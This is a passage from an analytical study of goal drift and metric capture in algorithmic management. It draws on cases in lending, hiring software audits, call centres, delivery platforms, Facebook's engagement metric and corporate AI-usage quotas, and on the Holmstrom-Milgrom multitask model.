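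The dissertation includes a real case that fits the more hopeful view. Human traders at a company called AllGI preselected 22 trading algorithms and defined what counted as a good trade, and a machine-learning system chose among the algorithms. At first the system traded on its own. The company then began showing traders the system's performance estimate for each algorithm and the number of past trades behind it. The share of trades in which the traders' choice matched the system's rose from 5.3% to 34.0%, and the combined performance of traders and system showed a statistically significant improvement. The traders followed the advice less in difficult markets, where the system had less experience. Sturm compared one period with the next at a single company, so changes in the market could explain some of the improvement.

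AllGI's traders were still trading, so they could check the advice against their own experience, and they could soon compare each trade with a benchmark price. A call centre has no such benchmark for whether a caller felt well treated. The simulations don't address this problem either, because they measure how well an organization learns, not whether it is learning the right thing. An organization could learn very efficiently how to raise empathy scores and still have the wrong objective.

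### Rejected applicants leave no outcome

Even a log of every decision can lack the outcomes that would show the fault, because the organization learns how a decision turned out only for the people it accepted. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels.

Suppose a lender's software approves or rejects 1,000 applicants, 800 with steady jobs and 200 freelancers, and 90% of each group would repay. The software treats irregular income as a sign of risk, so it approves everyone with a steady job and rejects every freelancer.

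| Group | Applied | Approved | Repaid | Defaulted | Rejected but would have repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 800 | 800 | 720 | 80 | 0 |
| Freelance | 200 | 0 | no record | no record | 180 |

A year later, the lender's records show 720 loans repaid and 80 in default. If the software predicted that 90% would be repaid, it looks perfectly accurate. The records don't include the last column. When the lender retrains the software on the new results, the data contain no freelancers, so they can't correct the mistake.

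The lender discovers wrongful approvals when borrowers default, but it never discovers wrongful rejections, and this can turn a fixed error into drift. Suppose the lender wants to lend to everyone who will repay, but rewards its credit team for a low default rate. The team raises the approval threshold, defaults fall, and the team raises it again the next year. Each year the default rate improves while the lender rejects more people who would have repaid, although nobody in authority decided that it should.

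The lender can get the missing data by occasionally overriding its software. Suppose the software estimates that only 60% of freelancers would repay, and the lender approves 20 of them at random. If 18 repay, the estimate is almost certainly too low, because at a true rate of 60% the chance of 18 or more repayments is about 0.4%. Only two borrowers default in this test, but about eight would have if the estimate had been right, and a manager accountable for the default rate has little reason to take that risk.

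The hospital study largely avoided this problem because patients had medical records whether or not they had entered the programme. But doctors can only record conditions in patients who come in, so if Black patients got less care, the count of chronic conditions probably understated how much sicker they were.

### Four million job applications

Hiring software has the same blind spot on a larger scale. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random profiles in the pymetrics database. It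 then used the model to determine which applicants to recommend.

The employers presumably wanted people who would do the job well, but their models were built to find people who played the games like existing staff. If an employer later retrained its model on staff whom an earlier version had recommended, the model could favor an even narrower range of applicants, and nobody would have data on how the rejected applicants would have performed. The study does not show that this happened.

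Under a US guideline, a selection process has an adverse impact on a group if the group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the most selected group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all applications, pymetrics' models recommended 58.3% of White and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the threshold. The vendor's own researchers had earlier reported a similar result. But when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, they found that 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% on Asian applicants. About 26% of all applications from Black applicants had gone to those positions.

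An invented case shows how pooling hides this. Suppose 100 White and 100 Black people apply for each of two jobs. For the warehouse job, the software recommends 60 White and 42 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70, which fails. For the office job, it recommends 50 White and 62 Black applicants. Across both jobs, it recommends 110 White and 104 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.95. An auditor who sees only the pooled figures finds nothing wrong, but a rejected warehouse applicant gains nothing from the recommendations for the office job.

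Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics run 1,000 randomly drawn applicants through 495 of its models, a test that nobody can do with human recruiters. Each of the 939 applicants whose results came back would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models. Among real applicants to ten positions, by contrast, 4% had received none, which is more than chance would produce. To study human and mixed screening in a comparable way, earlier researchers had to invent applicants and send out 83,000 applications. Results for the other 61 applicants were missing from the rerun because pymetrics had changed its infrastructure over the years, so an organization that wants to rerun old decisions has to maintain its old systems.

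Most applicants did not report their race, and the test excluded positions where fewer than 30 did, so Bommasani and colleagues think they probably undercounted. They also had no measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models selected among them. They could show that groups fared differently, but not that the software had rejected people who would have done the job well. Detecting goal drift would usually require evidence of such rejections.

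### When a log reveals drift

The hiring study depended on the consent of the vendor, pymetrics, which granted access under a confidentiality agreement and gave up any right to veto the research. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same, and they suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access. An employer that buys screening software may be no more able than an outsider to detect drift if it receives scores without the objective or the training data.

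New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) cites a count of 391 covered employers, of which only 5% had posted an audit. Of the posted audits, 96% reported ratios above 0.80. Employers have discretion over whether the law applies to them, so the few that post may well be those with good results. The city's guidance also appears to let a vendor pool data from several employers, and such pooling hid the disparities at pymetrics.

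*Applied and Filtered* also shows that an audit can miss a problem if it covers only the end of a process. At Barcelona's public employment agency, women made up 51.5% of people registered and 49.8% of people hired, which is not a significant gap. But an audit of each stage found five disparities. In shortlisting, for example, the ratio between the sexes was 0.786 for mid-salary jobs and 0.758 for full-time jobs.

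Drift also grows over time, so a system that passes an audit can fail a year later. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) observes that outside audits of commercial systems are almost always built by hand and run once. The log must also cover what people do with the output. At the Dutch police station, a perfect record of the software's predictions would not have shown that the officers had stopped using them.

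A call centre could meet these conditions fairly cheaply. Each quarter, it could have people judge 200 recorded calls from across the range of scores without seeing the scores. If calls with the same score got worse from quarter to quarter, the company would learn within months that the score no longer tracked the goal. But the check needs people who can tell a good call from a bad one and whose standards don't change, so the company should include some old calls each time to see whether the judges still mark them the same way. If delegation has left nobody with that skill, the company will have complete recordings but no second measure to check the score against.

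## The view that the goal is the employer's and the loss is one of power

Suppose the call centre runs this check for a year and finds that callers get no more help from agents with high scores than from agents with low ones. An analyst reports this to the directors, who change nothing. The company shows the scores to prospective clients, and they keep signing contracts. Better records would not help, because the directors already know about the gap and accept it.

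Labour process theorists start from the fact that an employer who hires somebody for eight hours has bought the person's time but still has to turn it into work. Employer and worker want partly different things from those hours, and the employer decides what the software rewards. These theorists therefore expect cases in which a system seems to workers or the public to have strayed from its purpose but serves its owner's purpose very well. On this view, people under algorithmic management can often see what is wrong with an objective but have no say in what it should be.

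### Contested terrain and six mechanisms of control

The title of economist Richard Edwards's 1979 book, *Contested Terrain*, became one of the tradition's best-known phrases. Heron (1982) explains in *The Anatomy of Work* that Edwards saw the workplace as a constant struggle over how much work a day's pay should buy. Workers resist speed-ups, openly or secretly, and employers look for ways to gain the advantage. Edwards described three: a boss who gives orders in person, machinery that sets the pace, and a system of rules and job ladders.

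Heron doubts Edwards's history. Textile mills had machine-paced work well before 1900, and North American railways had bureaucratic rules in the 1850s, long before Edwards says such rules spread. Heron also points out that workers fought hard in the 1930s and 1940s to make employers accept rules instead of foremen's whims. A system of control can therefore include things that workers won.

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) applies Edwards's ideas to software. Edwards divided control into directing, evaluating and disciplining workers. Kellogg and colleagues review research in several fields and identify two ways employers use algorithms for each.

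| Purpose | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Recommending | Uber nudged drivers to go home when three passengers in a row reported feeling unsafe |
| Direct | Restricting | Uber's app hid a passenger's destination until the driver had accepted the ride |
| Evaluate | Recording | Handheld scanners in a warehouse logged lateness and searches in the wrong bin, and a persistently low score alerted a manager |
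| Evaluate | Rating | A company combined managers', colleagues' and clients' ratings of contractors with budget and deadline records in one "kharma" score |
| Discipline | Replacing | Ride-hailing platforms deactivated drivers with low passenger ratings or acceptance rates |
| Discipline | Rewarding | An employer ran a basketball-themed game in which salespeople scored by closing deals |

Uber's app hid the destination from drivers, who saw this as a fault because they needed it to judge whether a trip would pay. The same feature could look like a success to Uber, which presumably wanted somebody to accept the unprofitable trips too.

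Kellogg and colleagues argue that employers create such gaps in information deliberately. An employer that describes a system as fully automated plays down its own part in setting it up, which leaves workers unsure whom to complain to. When one online marketplace for skilled freelancers replaced an open star rating with a secret one, the freelancers no longer knew what the rating measured. Platforms keep ratings secret partly to stop people from manipulating them, which is a reasonable precaution against metric capture. But secrecy also prevents workers from challenging what the rating rewards, so it doesn't by itself show an employer's motive.

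The technology does not determine how harsh the control is. Kellogg and colleagues cite a comparison of platforms that offered similar small online tasks. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, workers competed for tasks and had to be constantly on call, while CloudFactory limited how much each worker could take on, which reduced competition and let people choose their hours more freely. The comparison supports the claim that employers choose the objective, but most of the research on algorithmic control that Kellogg and colleagues review concerns platforms, where workers have unusually little power.

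Michael Burawoy, whose *Manufacturing Consent* Heron also reviews, took a job as a machine operator in a Chicago plant to find out why workers go along with a system that favours the employer. He and his workmates became absorbed in "making out", or producing enough to earn the piecework bonus. He concluded that by playing this game they accepted its rules and lost sight of who profited from it. Minotakis (2026), in *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy*, applies his ideas to algorithmic management. Companies such as Amazon now build games into the work themselves. If Burawoy was right, agents who chase an empathy score may stop asking what it is for. Heron objects that Burawoy describes the game in detail without proving that it has this effect, and that people who need their wages would turn up anyway.

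### A logistics company and its sensors

Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling (2024), in *Between control and participation*, studied a company whose managers did not set out to watch individual workers, but whose workers still ended up with little influence. The company, which they call LogisticsCorp, is headquartered in Germany and has more than 10,000 employees across Europe. It brought in a software firm of about 50 people to measure manual work. Workers wore sensors, and engineers installed others around the site. The software recognized movements such as walking, bending and lifting, and used them to calculate walking distances, waiting times and bottlenecks.

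Krzywdzinski and colleagues divide the process into three phases. In the goal formation phase, LogisticsCorp's central production department negotiated with its site managers, the software firm and the works council. The works council represents employees, and German law requires its approval for technology that can monitor performance. The department wanted to replace gut feeling with data and had no specific savings targets at first. After trials at four sites, the parties agreed that participation would be voluntary, that the data would be anonymous, and that the company would use the data to improve processes and not to monitor individuals. The software could have tracked workers in real time, but the agreement forbade it.

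During data production, process engineers and data scientists worked with local managers and workers. They first asked workers which steps caused trouble, then measured for two weeks. Workers had some power in this phase because they could spoil the data. Engineers reported that people who distrusted the measurement left off the wearables, removed sensors or deliberately worked more slowly. Management therefore made an effort to reassure them. Some still called themselves "lab rats", and they accepted the sensors mainly because they trusted the works council and their shift leaders.

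Process engineers led the data analysis, with data scientists and local managers, and workers took no part. One engineer described working through about 500 charts to find anomalies. The resulting proposals included shorter walking routes, new packaging machines and racks that required less bending. Management promised that nobody would lose their job.

A delivery platform gets much of its data automatically because couriers work through its app. LogisticsCorp needed help from workers to produce its data, and they could refuse. It also had to satisfy site managers and a works council that already had powers. It could automate far fewer decisions because it needed engineers who understood the work to interpret the charts. Krzywdzinski and colleagues credit these conditions, and German law in particular, with leading the company to fix processes instead of pressing individuals to work faster.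 They studied only one company, so they cannot tell how much the law contributed. But the case supports a complaint in *Algorithms and Control* that researchers too readily equate algorithmic management with direct control and underestimate workers' power to shape it.

Krzywdzinski and colleagues warn that once management has such detailed data, it may stop asking workers how to improve the work. Their evidence for this is thinner, because their 16 formal interviews were with managers, engineers and data scientists, and they spoke to workers only informally during a two-day visit. LogisticsCorp held no regular workshops where workers could suggest improvements, but the study does not show that it had held any before the sensors arrived.

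The agreement also helps people detect drift, because it put the system's purpose in writing. If a site manager began to rank individual workers by their sensor data, anyone could point to the clause that forbade it. But the agreement mainly covered what LogisticsCorp could measure and how it could use the data, and workers still had no part in interpreting the results.

### Harms that managers know about

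*Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* (Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe, 2026) draws on interviews with 34 call centre workers in the United Kingdom and Greece. One in Greece said that the job was not to help the caller but that "you are meant to please the system". An interviewee at the British company BT recalled an older adviser who tended to listen to the customer before starting on the work. His cases took too long, and the company eventually managed him out. The system was punishing the right behaviour if BT wanted advisers to listen, but it was working if BT mainly wanted more calls an hour.

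Dencik and colleagues found that the workers tended to "see through" the software to the business model and the managers behind it, and many did not blame the software itself. One BT worker said that management knew the systems and working conditions were poor and tried to compensate with activities such as three-legged races around the car park. If managers do know about such problems, that would explain why a harm can persist for years after everyone has noticed it, which lost skills and missing data do not explain. But a worker's impression of what managers know is weak evidence. Dencik and colleagues recruited many of the BT workers through union contacts and did not interview the senior managers.

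### When the employer loses

An employer's intentions are a less convincing explanation when the employer also loses. Another BT worker complained that mandatory scripts lengthened calls that managers wanted kept short. BT may have had another reason to require the scripts, such as legal caution, but they worsened its results on its own measure, call length.

Delivery platforms lost money more plainly in *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 37 interviews with 17 current and former managers from ten food and grocery platforms. One manager described a scheme in which a courier posed as a customer, ordered a meal, collected it and then had the order cancelled. The platform still had to pay the restaurant for the food it had prepared, and the restaurant gave the courier a share. Other couriers faked their GPS location or used duplicate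 accounts. The platforms were paying for records of deliveries, which couriers had learned to produce without making the deliveries. Managers said that they often discovered such schemes by chance and struggled to spot them within the first week or two.

Labour process theorists can explain why couriers would do this, and how they unwittingly helped to build tighter controls when the platforms closed the loopholes. But an employer that discovers by luck what it has been paying for does not fully control its own system. In *Principles of Algorithmic Management* (2024), Stark and Vanden Broeck call it an "ideological fantasy" that senior managers directly see every part of a platform's operations. They also consider the control of labour too narrow a frame, since algorithms manage customers and suppliers too. Their essay is theoretical, but the fake orders fit this wider view well because the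 scheme needed a restaurant as well as a courier.

The telecommunications company whose sales staff pretended to follow its models also fits this view poorly. Kellogg and colleagues report that the staff earned commission and often disagreed with the software's choice of the best customers to target. The commission gave them much the same reason as the company to find people who would buy. Part of the dispute was therefore about which method worked, and the company could have learned from it whichever side had more power.

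### How to tell drift from intention

One way to tell drift from intention is to show the gap to the people who have authority over the objective and see whether they treat it as an error. This means changing what the system rewards, or at least spending money or effort on trying to, rather than just expressing concern. The delivery platforms responded to fake orders and false locations with new checks, and Amazon scrapped its recruiting engine, so these companies appear not to have wanted what their systems were doing. The call centre's directors kept the empathy score, which suggests they were content with it.

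The directors' decision does not prove that they wanted the gap all along. The score may have drifted for two years without anyone intending it to, and become the company's deliberate objective only when the directors saw the analyst's results and kept it. To learn what they wanted earlier, an investigator would need a record from that time, such as the brief they gave the vendor.

A failure to act can also have innocent causes. Dasgupta and colleagues found that platform managers weigh the losses from gaming against what the business can bear, and the benefits of new checks against the friction they cause. A manager may therefore consider a payment a mistake but still allow it because preventing it would delay honest couriers. Refusing a cheap correction is stronger evidence of what people in authority intend. If the analyst offered the directors a free replacement score based on repeat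 calls, and they turned it down because the old one looked better to clients, their intention would be fairly clear.

The test can also mislead in the other direction. A company that was happy with its objective may change it after a newspaper exposes the harm, then call the old objective a mistake. It helps to know whether the company acted before or after the publicity, and whether the old objective later came back under a new name.

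Whom the investigator asks also matters. *The Algorithm's Middlemen*, a study of Amazon's Polish warehouses, describes the role of middle managers as increasingly complex and contested. A site manager may welcome something that head office would want to correct. Workers may have nobody to show the gap to, because algorithms can keep them from contacting a human manager, as Kellogg and colleagues note. An employer that is hard to reach can benefit from a gap for years without having to decide whether it wants the gap.

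### Where the three views part

All three views can be partly right about the same organization. A company may have lost the people who would notice a harm, still have the data to find it, and not care enough to look. But the views lead to different expectations on four questions.

| Question | If delegation removes the people who would notice | If algorithms make drift easier to find | If the loss is one of power |
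|---|---|---|---|
| Do metrics hide the damage they do? | Yes, and for longer as experience fades | Only until someone checks a second measure | Often not, but managers tolerate damage that others bear |
| Do workarounds inform managers? | Rarely, because managers no longer understand the work | Yes, if they leave traces in the data | Yes, but managers use what they learn to tighten control |
| Do supervisors catch errors? | Less and less as they lose practice | More often, if they have good records and use them | They may, but cannot change the objective |
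| Do challenges reach the objective? | Seldom, because few people can say what is wrong with it | Yes, once the evidence is clear | Only if workers or the public have power over the employer |

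## Whether a targeted metric hides the damage it does

Around 1990, Americans were arguing about whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills, which the tests did not measure. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modeled work with several tasks and showed when the opponents would be right. Their model also explains how metric capture arises.

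Suppose the staff of a help desk divide their attention between closing tickets and fixing customers' problems. Call the attention they give to closing t₁ and the attention they give to fixing t₂. Software counts the closures, but nothing measures whether a fix worked. The employer pays a fixed wage s and a bonus b for measured closing:

pay = s + b × (t₁ + error)

The error is luck, such as a run of easy tickets. Work also has a personal cost C, which depends only on the total, because a minute is equally tiring on either task. Leaving aside any dislike of risk, an employee tries to make this as large as possible:

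s + b × t₁ − C(t₁ + t₂)

An employee who moves a minute from fixing to closing earns more without getting more tired. That remains true however many minutes she has already moved, so even a small bonus for closing eventually draws all her attention away from fixing. To get both tasks done, the employer would have to reward extra effort on each at the same rate. It can't reward fixing because it doesn't measure it, so the rate for closing has to be zero too.

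Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and don't mind how they divide that work between tasks. If the unmeasured task is indispensable, the best contract in their model is a fixed wage with no bonus. Counting closures more accurately does not change this.

Tasks usually compete less completely than that. For the general case with one unmeasured task, Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus:

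b = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r × σ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more closing and a little more fixing are worth to the employer. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as someone does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how much doing one task adds to the burden of the other. The employee's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the amount of luck in the measurement. If B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ all equal 1 and there is no luck, the formula becomes b = 1 − C₁₂. The best bonus is then 1 if the tasks don't affect each other and 0.5 if C₁₂ is 0.5. If work on one task makes the other easier and C₁₂ is −0.5, the best bonus is 1.5.

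The employer in this model knows what fixing is worth and how staff will respond to a bonus. It may deliberately give up some fixing to get more closing, which would not be goal drift. Drift can begin when a real employer sets the bonus as if the tasks did not compete. The model explains why staff would then neglect fixing, but not why the employer would fail to notice.

### A help desk that closes more and solves less

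In an invented case, a help desk closes 800 tickets a day and solves the problem in 95% of them. The system then starts rewarding closures. Staff begin closing tickets after sending a standard reply, and the share solved falls to 70%.

| Per day | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets closed | 800 | 950 | +19% |
| Truly solved | 760 | 665 | −12.5% |
| Closed but unsolved | 40 | 285 | about 7 times as many |
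| Unsolved cases expected among 50 random customers | 2 or 3 | 15 | about 6 times as many |

A manager whose dashboard shows only the first row sees a 19% gain, while the second row, which is the goal, has fallen by 12.5%. Some of the damage may even appear as progress, because a customer whose problem persists will probably write again and give staff another ticket to close.

Calling back 50 customers chosen at random would reveal the problem in a little over four hours, at five minutes a call. If the desk still solved 95% of cases, the chance of finding eight or more unsolved ones would be about 0.3%. If it solved only 70%, the chance of finding fewer than eight would be about 0.7%. A manager who investigated whenever the count reached eight would therefore seldom investigate needlessly or miss a fall to 70%.

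Smaller changes take longer to detect. If the solved share slips from 95% to 90%, the expected daily count of unsolved cases rises only from 2.5 to 5, which could easily be chance. Over 20 working days, however, the manager would expect about 100 unsolved cases instead of 50. A lower share also doesn't prove that the desk is doing worse overall, so the manager needs to know both the share solved and the number of closures. At 950 closures a day, the desk would still solve 760 problems if the share fell to 80%, and the goal suffers only if the share falls below that.

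### Clicks in New York and Paris

The model treats a metric as a source of pay, but people also respond to what a number means to them. *Counting Clicks* (Christin, 2018) compares a news website in New York with one in Paris. Both had software that reported how many people clicked on their articles. A website that attracts more visitors can earn more from advertisers (Stanford News, 2018).

*Metrics at Work*, Christin's study based on four years of fieldwork and more than a hundred interviews, describes two newsrooms that reacted to metrics in nearly opposite ways. In New York, editors made significant decisions based on the metrics, while staff journalists were relatively unconcerned. In Paris, editors were conflicted about the metrics, and staff writers fixated on them. Christin traces these differences to the separate histories of American and French journalism. Equipment or stated aims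 would be a weaker explanation, because the media groups had similar editorial goals, technological tools and even office furniture.

The software showed everyone the clicks, but editors in the two cities responded differently, and so did writers. The technology therefore did not determine who would care about the clicks. An organization can't tell from a vendor's description of a dashboard which of its staff will start working to improve the numbers.

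The people able to notice damage may also differ between the two newsrooms. A New York writer who ignored traffic could still judge an article by other standards, but editors made the decisions. In Paris, the people with doubts were in charge of the people preoccupied with clicks. That might make a correction easier in Paris, though this is an inference from the pattern Christin describes. She compared how journalists used and understood the figures, which does not establish that either website's journalism got worse. With only two newsrooms, it is also hard to separate national traditions from the peculiarities of each site.

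### Facebook and meaningful social interactions

During 2017, Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less, and the company feared they might eventually leave. That December, according to a CNN report republished by KEYT, Facebook planned to refocus its News Feed on a new metric called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). The News Feed is the personalized stream of posts where users spend most of their time. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced the change in January 2018 and said it would strengthen bonds between friends and family and improve users' well-being. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

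The Wall Street Journal later obtained internal documents about the change. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes an internal points system in which a like was worth one point. A reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation was worth five, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

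An angry comment could add as much to the metric as 30 likes. A post by the online publisher BuzzFeed about things that "almost all white people" say drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment had counted as significant, they would have earned 480,000 points before any multipliers.

The change worked by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. One memo also reported that people found posts from close connections more meaningful. But when Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many felt that their feeds had got worse. In the autumn, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, wrote to Facebook that the ranking rewarded divisive material and that his staff felt pressure to produce it. In April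 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that a Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the algorithm.

These complaints are uneven evidence. BuzzFeed had lost traffic and wanted the ranking changed, and the Polish team was estimating its own behaviour. About 14 months after the change, Nieman Lab described a report by an outside tracking company, NewsWhip, in which angry reactions dominated many pages, but it cautioned that such content might have become more common even without the change. Facebook's spokesman told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions. The researchers made the narrower claim that the ranking rewarded divisive and false posts. Early tests gave that claim some support, because false content about civic and health matters spread less when Facebook gave less weight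 to the comments and reshares it predicted further down a chain of sharing.

| Date | Time since the change | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2018 | About 6 months | Surveyed users, many of whom said their feeds had got worse |
| April 2019 | 15 months | A data scientist proposed limiting reshares that reach people who don't know the original poster |
| Spring 2020 | About 27 months | Reduced the weight on predicted reshares and comments for civic and health information |
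| August 2021 | 43 months | Announced wider tests of giving less weight to predicted comments and shares of political content |

Someone who looked only at the points would have missed the damage, because a quarrel raised them. The surveys revealed it within months, so failure to see the damage explains only a small part of the delay. Finding the cause and designing a remedy took longer. After that, the obstacle was deciding whether to adopt a remedy. In April 2020, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, presented several remedies to Zuckerberg, including a wider version of the change to civic and health posts. She wrote in a memo that he was open to testing it, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

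Facebook was judging a correction to the metric by its effect on the metric. If Zuckerberg mainly wanted users to be better off, this was metric capture at the top of the company. But the documents show that Facebook had introduced MSI partly to stop engagement from falling, and the metric was working for that purpose. The unwanted effects may have begun as drift. James Barnes, a former employee, told the Journal that the platform had become too complex for the company to understand how the change might backfire. Once Zuckerberg had heard the researchers' case and declined the wider remedy, the remaining gap was at least partly his choice, as predicted by the view that the loss is one of power. However, Stepanov's memo is her own account of the meeting, and the company eventually moved in the direction her team had proposed.

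### A quota for using AI

Some companies have recently set targets for how much their staff use AI. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies a large Chinese maker of medical devices, which it calls MedTech Corp. In March 2025, the company gave about 5,000 employees outside production an AI assistant that could search its technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. With it, a salesperson could prepare for a hospital visit in about ten minutes instead of 40 to 60. By the end of the month, only 14.8% of employees had tried it.

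The chief executive's office then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. Staff who missed the target got a warning the first time and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, if they missed it repeatedly. The company presumably wanted its staff to work better with AI, but the target it enforced was the number of queries.

Measured use rose quickly, and by the end of June 59.1% of employees had tried the assistant. Some may have found it useful, but 31% of queries made under the 200-query target either repeated one that the same employee had submitted that month or had nothing to do with work. Among active users, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries in a month and only 5% went above 220. Staff submitted about 3% of the month's queries on each working day in the first half of the month, and 7% to 8% on each of the last few days.

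Headquarters lowered the target from 200 queries to 100 in July because branches had reported that employees found 200 time-consuming and hard to complete. It had not discovered the gaming. The platform stored the full text and time of every query, but headquarters did not review usage or content before deciding. Researchers could later identify the gaming in detail from the log, which supports part of the view that algorithms make drift easier to find. But the company itself apparently did not recognize that the target rewarded the wrong thing.

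The company also announced the new target so loosely that it created something close to an experiment. The chief executive's office sent a memo instead of a formal notice, and some branches waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched in July, eight switched later in the year and 15 were still enforcing the old target in December. Gong and colleagues compared changes in employees' behaviour between branches that had switched and those that had not.

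The lower target reduced use by about 29 queries per employee a month, or 30% of the average. About 26 of those 29 were repeated or off-task. Useful queries fell by fewer than three. That drop is not statistically significant, but the margin of error allows for a loss of about 12. Among more than 500 sales employees, monthly sales rose by 7%. A manager who watched only the query count would have seen a sharp decline in AI use and might have restored the old target.

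The sales figure is less certain than the change in queries. It comes from eight branches, and its margin of error runs from roughly 1% to 13%. Gong and colleagues also cannot tell whether sales rose because staff had more time, used the assistant better or had less to catch up on at the end of the month. Because the company introduced the original quota everywhere at once, they cannot tell whether staff would have been better off with no quota, though some might then never have tried the assistant.

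Amazon had a similar experience, but the cost of the waste was easier to see. The Decoder's *“Tokenmaxxing” spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* reports that the company wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and began tracking their token consumption in early 2026. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes, and using more of them costs more. Some employees had AI agents perform unnecessary tasks to climb the leaderboard. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that Amazon had told staff token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several worried that managers watched it anyway. In the model's terms, staff acted as though there were a bonus, even though the company said it was zero.

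Amazon closed the leaderboard on 29 May, according to the Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees*. The official reason was that it had achieved its purpose of encouraging people to use AI. Employees quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated* suspected the real reasons were cheating and expense, and one admitted cheating after managers said they weren't using AI enough. The closure came less than three weeks after the Financial Times reported the cheating, so publicity may have been another reason.

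The comparison with MedTech Corp suggests that damage is harder to overlook when it appears in a figure somebody already watches. Wasted tokens add to a computing bill, but a salesperson's wasted afternoon doesn't appear on any bill. Other companies also reacted to the cost. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' AI use by June. However, a bill doesn't show whether the work got worse, and a cap on spending could also stop useful work.

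Amazon has kept using such measures. In a memo to the company's software engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) calls token counts and similar metrics "deeply flawed" and warns against treating them as targets. Terkowitz says the company uses them because long-term outcomes are slow to appear and hard to measure, and because the metrics still correlate well with the outputs that matter. Even if that correlation is real, it may not hold once teams are under pressure to raise the metric, which is the problem Goodhart's law describes. One team may use more AI because it has more work that suits AI, and another team will not get more done just by matching its token count. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, reports that the memo also encourages managers to ask whether the heaviest users' output is rising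 along with their use, which is a sensible check.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, propose rewarding outcomes instead, measured as independently verified task completion per unit of cost. In their simulations, this made AI-assisted work more efficient while largely preserving performance on verified tasks. At the help desk, it would mean paying for problems that a second person had confirmed were solved. But this works only if someone can verify what matters, and the multi-task problem returns for anything the verifier doesn't check, such as whether the customer understood the solution.

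### Comparing software with ordinary targets

People also corrupt targets that involve no software. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who in 1989 gave students answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating. The cases above include no comparison between algorithmic and ordinary targets, so they can't show that algorithmic ones hide damage more. These cases are also known because somebody found the damage. A target that hid its damage completely would produce no newspaper story or study, so known failures will make damage look easier to discover than it is.

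Software could increase the damage or make it easier to detect. It often measures one task more precisely, and in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula a smaller measurement variance, σ², usually justifies a larger bonus. If B₁, B₂, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are all 1 and C₁₂ is 0.5, the best bonus rises from about 0.29 to 0.5 as r × σ² falls from 1 to 0. Even a well-informed employer would then reward closures more strongly and accept less fixing, and an employer who had misjudged how much the tasks compete could do more harm than before. But software can also store evidence that a supervisor's tally would not contain, such as the text of 200 identical queries.

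A company with many help desks could run the comparison by randomly assigning some desks to a supervisor who counts closed tickets and others to software that counts them, with the same bonus for the same count. Every week, researchers would call back 50 customers of each desk to ask whether their problems had been solved, without telling the desk's managers the results. They would record how far the share of solved problems fell and how many weeks passed before a manager wrote that the target was at fault.

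If the solved share fell further under software, the software would be doing more damage, but managers might also notice it sooner. The software would be hiding damage only if managers took longer to identify a loss of the same size. In a third group of desks, the software could display the call-back results next to the closures. If managers there found the fault as quickly as those with a human tally, while managers who saw only closures took longer, the company could keep the software and fix the problem by adding the call-back results. The researchers would also need to agree on a solved share below which they would end the trial, because customers would otherwise go without help until managers noticed the fault.

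## Whether workarounds warn managers or mislead them

Suppose the help desk's software also sets a ten-minute limit for closing each ticket. Of every 100 problems, 80 take eight minutes to solve and 20 take 24 minutes. To stay within the limit, staff split each long problem into three tickets and close each one after eight minutes. The customers get proper help, and the record shows 140 tickets, none of them late.

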